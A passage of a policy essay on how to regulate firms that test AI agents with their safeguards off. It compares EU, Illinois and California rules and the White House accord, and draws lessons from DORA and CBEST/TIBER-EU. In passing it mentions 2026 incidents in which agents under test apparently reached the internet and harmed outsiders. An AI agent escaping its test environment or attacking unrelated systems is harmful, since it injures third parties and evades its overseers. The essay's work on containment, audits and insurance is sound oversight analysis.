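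| Illinois SB 315 | Independent audit of a large developer's compliance | No apparent standard for a test network |
| California SB 813, as introduced in 2025 | Voluntary certification by approved private bodies | No apparent standard for a test network |
| California AB 1405, as introduced in 2025 | Registration and conduct rules for AI auditors | No apparent standard for a test network |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary commitment to an external auditor | No apparent standard for a test network |

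The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes closest to covering evaluators' infrastructure. Signatories use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models and commits signatories to having qualified independent evaluators test them. Developers are exempt if the model is as safe as one already assessed, or if they search early and openly but can't find a qualified evaluator.

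To qualify, evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and appropriate information security, and they must agree to protect commercial secrets. These conditions mostly address theft from the evaluator by outsiders. A firm could encrypt every transcript and protect every key but still run its agents on machines with unrestricted internet access.

The AI Act separately requires developers of these models to report serious incidents. HSF Kramer notes that this duty applies in addition to any duty on the victim, and that the European Commission gained powers to enforce it on August 2, 2026. Whether a break-in counts as a serious incident depends on its consequences. The developer can't report an incident in an evaluator's environment until somebody notices it, so the duty gives the developer another reason to require prompt notice in its contract with the evaluator.

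The Illinois measure, SB 315, centres on an independent audit of whether a large developer follows its own published safety framework. An auditor could examine how the developer chooses its testers, if the framework covers that. But because the audit is of the developer, it would involve a tester's network only indirectly.

California's SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and given certified developers some protection against injury lawsuits. AB 1405, also a California bill, would have made AI auditors register with a state agency and follow rules on independence and reporting, but would not itself have required developers to get audits. A register could help a developer check whether an auditor has a record of misconduct, but it wouldn't show whether the auditor can contain an agent.

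President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but is voluntary and has no legal force. An external auditor might usefully ask how a company oversees its testing suppliers, but the accord doesn't make a supplier such as Irregular a party to any of its commitments.

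The administration's Super Intelligence Force went a little further in October, when it announced that AI companies must immediately report and remedy incidents. It isn't clear from Curi or Infobae whether a testing firm counts as an AI company, or what would happen to one that didn't report an incident.

### Would compulsory scrutiny increase dependence on a few firms?

A law that requires only compliance audits would add little demand for firms like Irregular, because many accountants, lawyers and security consultants could learn to compare a developer's records with its promises. Requiring independent hacking tests before release could add a lot, since building a realistic cyber range for a new model is much more specialised work that few firms do.

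Compulsory testing could also give developers a reason to overlook security faults at their evaluators. Today, a developer that finds an open connection at its evaluator can suspend the tests and release the model on its own judgement. If the law required an outside test and only one firm could do it, suspending that firm would delay the release. The Code's exception for developers that can't find an evaluator eases this pressure, but it lets them release models without an outside test.

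An auditor who only reads documents can leak secrets or miss a lie, while an evaluator that hosts a live agent with its safeguards off can harm people who have no connection with either company, for example if the agent breaks into their website. Rules that call both of them "auditors" could be too strict for the first or too lax for the second. It would make more sense to require all auditors to be independent and protect confidential information, and to add requirements for verified containment, monitoring and insurance for firms that host agents. A small policy group could then review a developer's safety framework without paying for a secure laboratory.

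### What finance does about its suppliers

The EU already has detailed rules for financial firms that rely on outside technology suppliers. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, banks, insurers and other financial firms that use a supplier remain "fully responsible" for meeting their own legal duties, so a bank can't excuse a failure to its regulator by blaming its cloud provider.

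DORA also sets terms for contracts. When a supplier supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the bank and its regulators rights of access, inspection and audit. If an inspection would affect the supplier's other customers, the parties can agree on another form of assurance. The supplier has to help when an incident occurs, and the bank needs a plan for leaving the supplier. Banks also keep a register of their technology contracts and must consider whether they depend too heavily on one supplier.

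Some suppliers matter to so many banks that European authorities supervise them directly. They designated the first 19, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, in November 2025. A lead overseer can inspect these companies, make recommendations and impose daily penalties on any that refuse to cooperate with its investigations. If a supplier doesn't address the risks, national regulators can, as a last resort, make banks suspend their use of it.

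The rule on responsibility would work well for AI testing. The developer chooses the evaluator and decides to remove the safeguards, so it should have to show that somebody checked the environment. The evaluator could still owe money to the developer and to victims. Mandatory audit terms would also help small developers that can't negotiate them, and so would a register showing which developers use the same testing environment.

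DORA's way of choosing critical suppliers would work less well for AI testing. It gives weight to how many important financial firms rely on a supplier and how hard the supplier is to replace. Irregular might meet an AI version of that test, because four leading developers have used the firm, but a smaller firm with one customer and a badly isolated network could cause just as much damage. Whether a testing firm counts as critical should depend mainly on what the agents it tests can do and whether their safeguards are off.

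An evaluator also differs from a bank's cloud provider in that its job is to find faults in its customer's product. If the law makes the developer fully responsible for the evaluator's security, the developer has another reason to control the evaluator. The fixed security standard and outside auditor proposed earlier would then become more important.

Banks also have supervisors with long-standing powers to inspect them and punish failures. Copying DORA's contract terms into an American testing agreement wouldn't create such a supervisor. The developer would have to enforce the terms itself, and it might not want to when a release is due.

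### Licensed attackers

Finance also has rules for testers who attack firms' systems. The Bank of England started CBEST in 2014, and the European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. Under both, testers use intelligence about real criminals to plan attacks on a financial firm's live systems. A small team inside the firm knows about the test and can stop it, but the firm's defenders don't know. The regulator follows the test.

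CBEST uses accredited companies, and the industry body CREST examines both the companies and the individuals who lead the attacks. TIBER-EU sets requirements for testers but leaves more of the checking to the financial firm. DORA makes tests of this kind compulsory for selected firms, generally at least every three years. It requires outside testers to have suitable skills and a good reputation, hold a certification or follow a recognised code of conduct, and provide independent assurance that they manage the risks of the test. They must also have insurance that covers misconduct and negligence.

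These last two requirements would be valuable in AI testing. An insurer would want to see connection tests before covering an evaluator, and would probably charge more without them. Insurance would also let a small firm afford to compensate someone whose database its agents had damaged. The policy would have to cover harm to outsiders and acts by agents, because some policies might exclude one or both.

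Personal accreditation would transfer less well to AI evaluations. In a bank test, the accredited person decides what to attack and can lose their licence for going too far, but in an AI evaluation the agent makes those decisions, thousands of times over, and certifying the engineer who started the run doesn't restrain it. Being skilled at breaking into networks also doesn't make someone skilled at sealing one. A licence for an AI evaluator should therefore apply to the test environment and expire when it changes substantially.

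A bank also agrees to be attacked, unlike the outsiders in the 2026 incidents. Under DORA, the attack phase of a bank's test alone normally lasts at least 12 weeks, while Irregular usually has two or three days. An accreditor couldn't attend every AI evaluation without slowing releases, but it could check the automatic controls beforehand and make surprise visits.

During such a visit, the accreditor could open one harmless route from a copy of the environment to a server it owns, without telling the evaluator which machine it had changed. If the evaluator's checks still let a run begin, the evaluator would lose permission to host agents with reduced safeguards until it fixed those checks.
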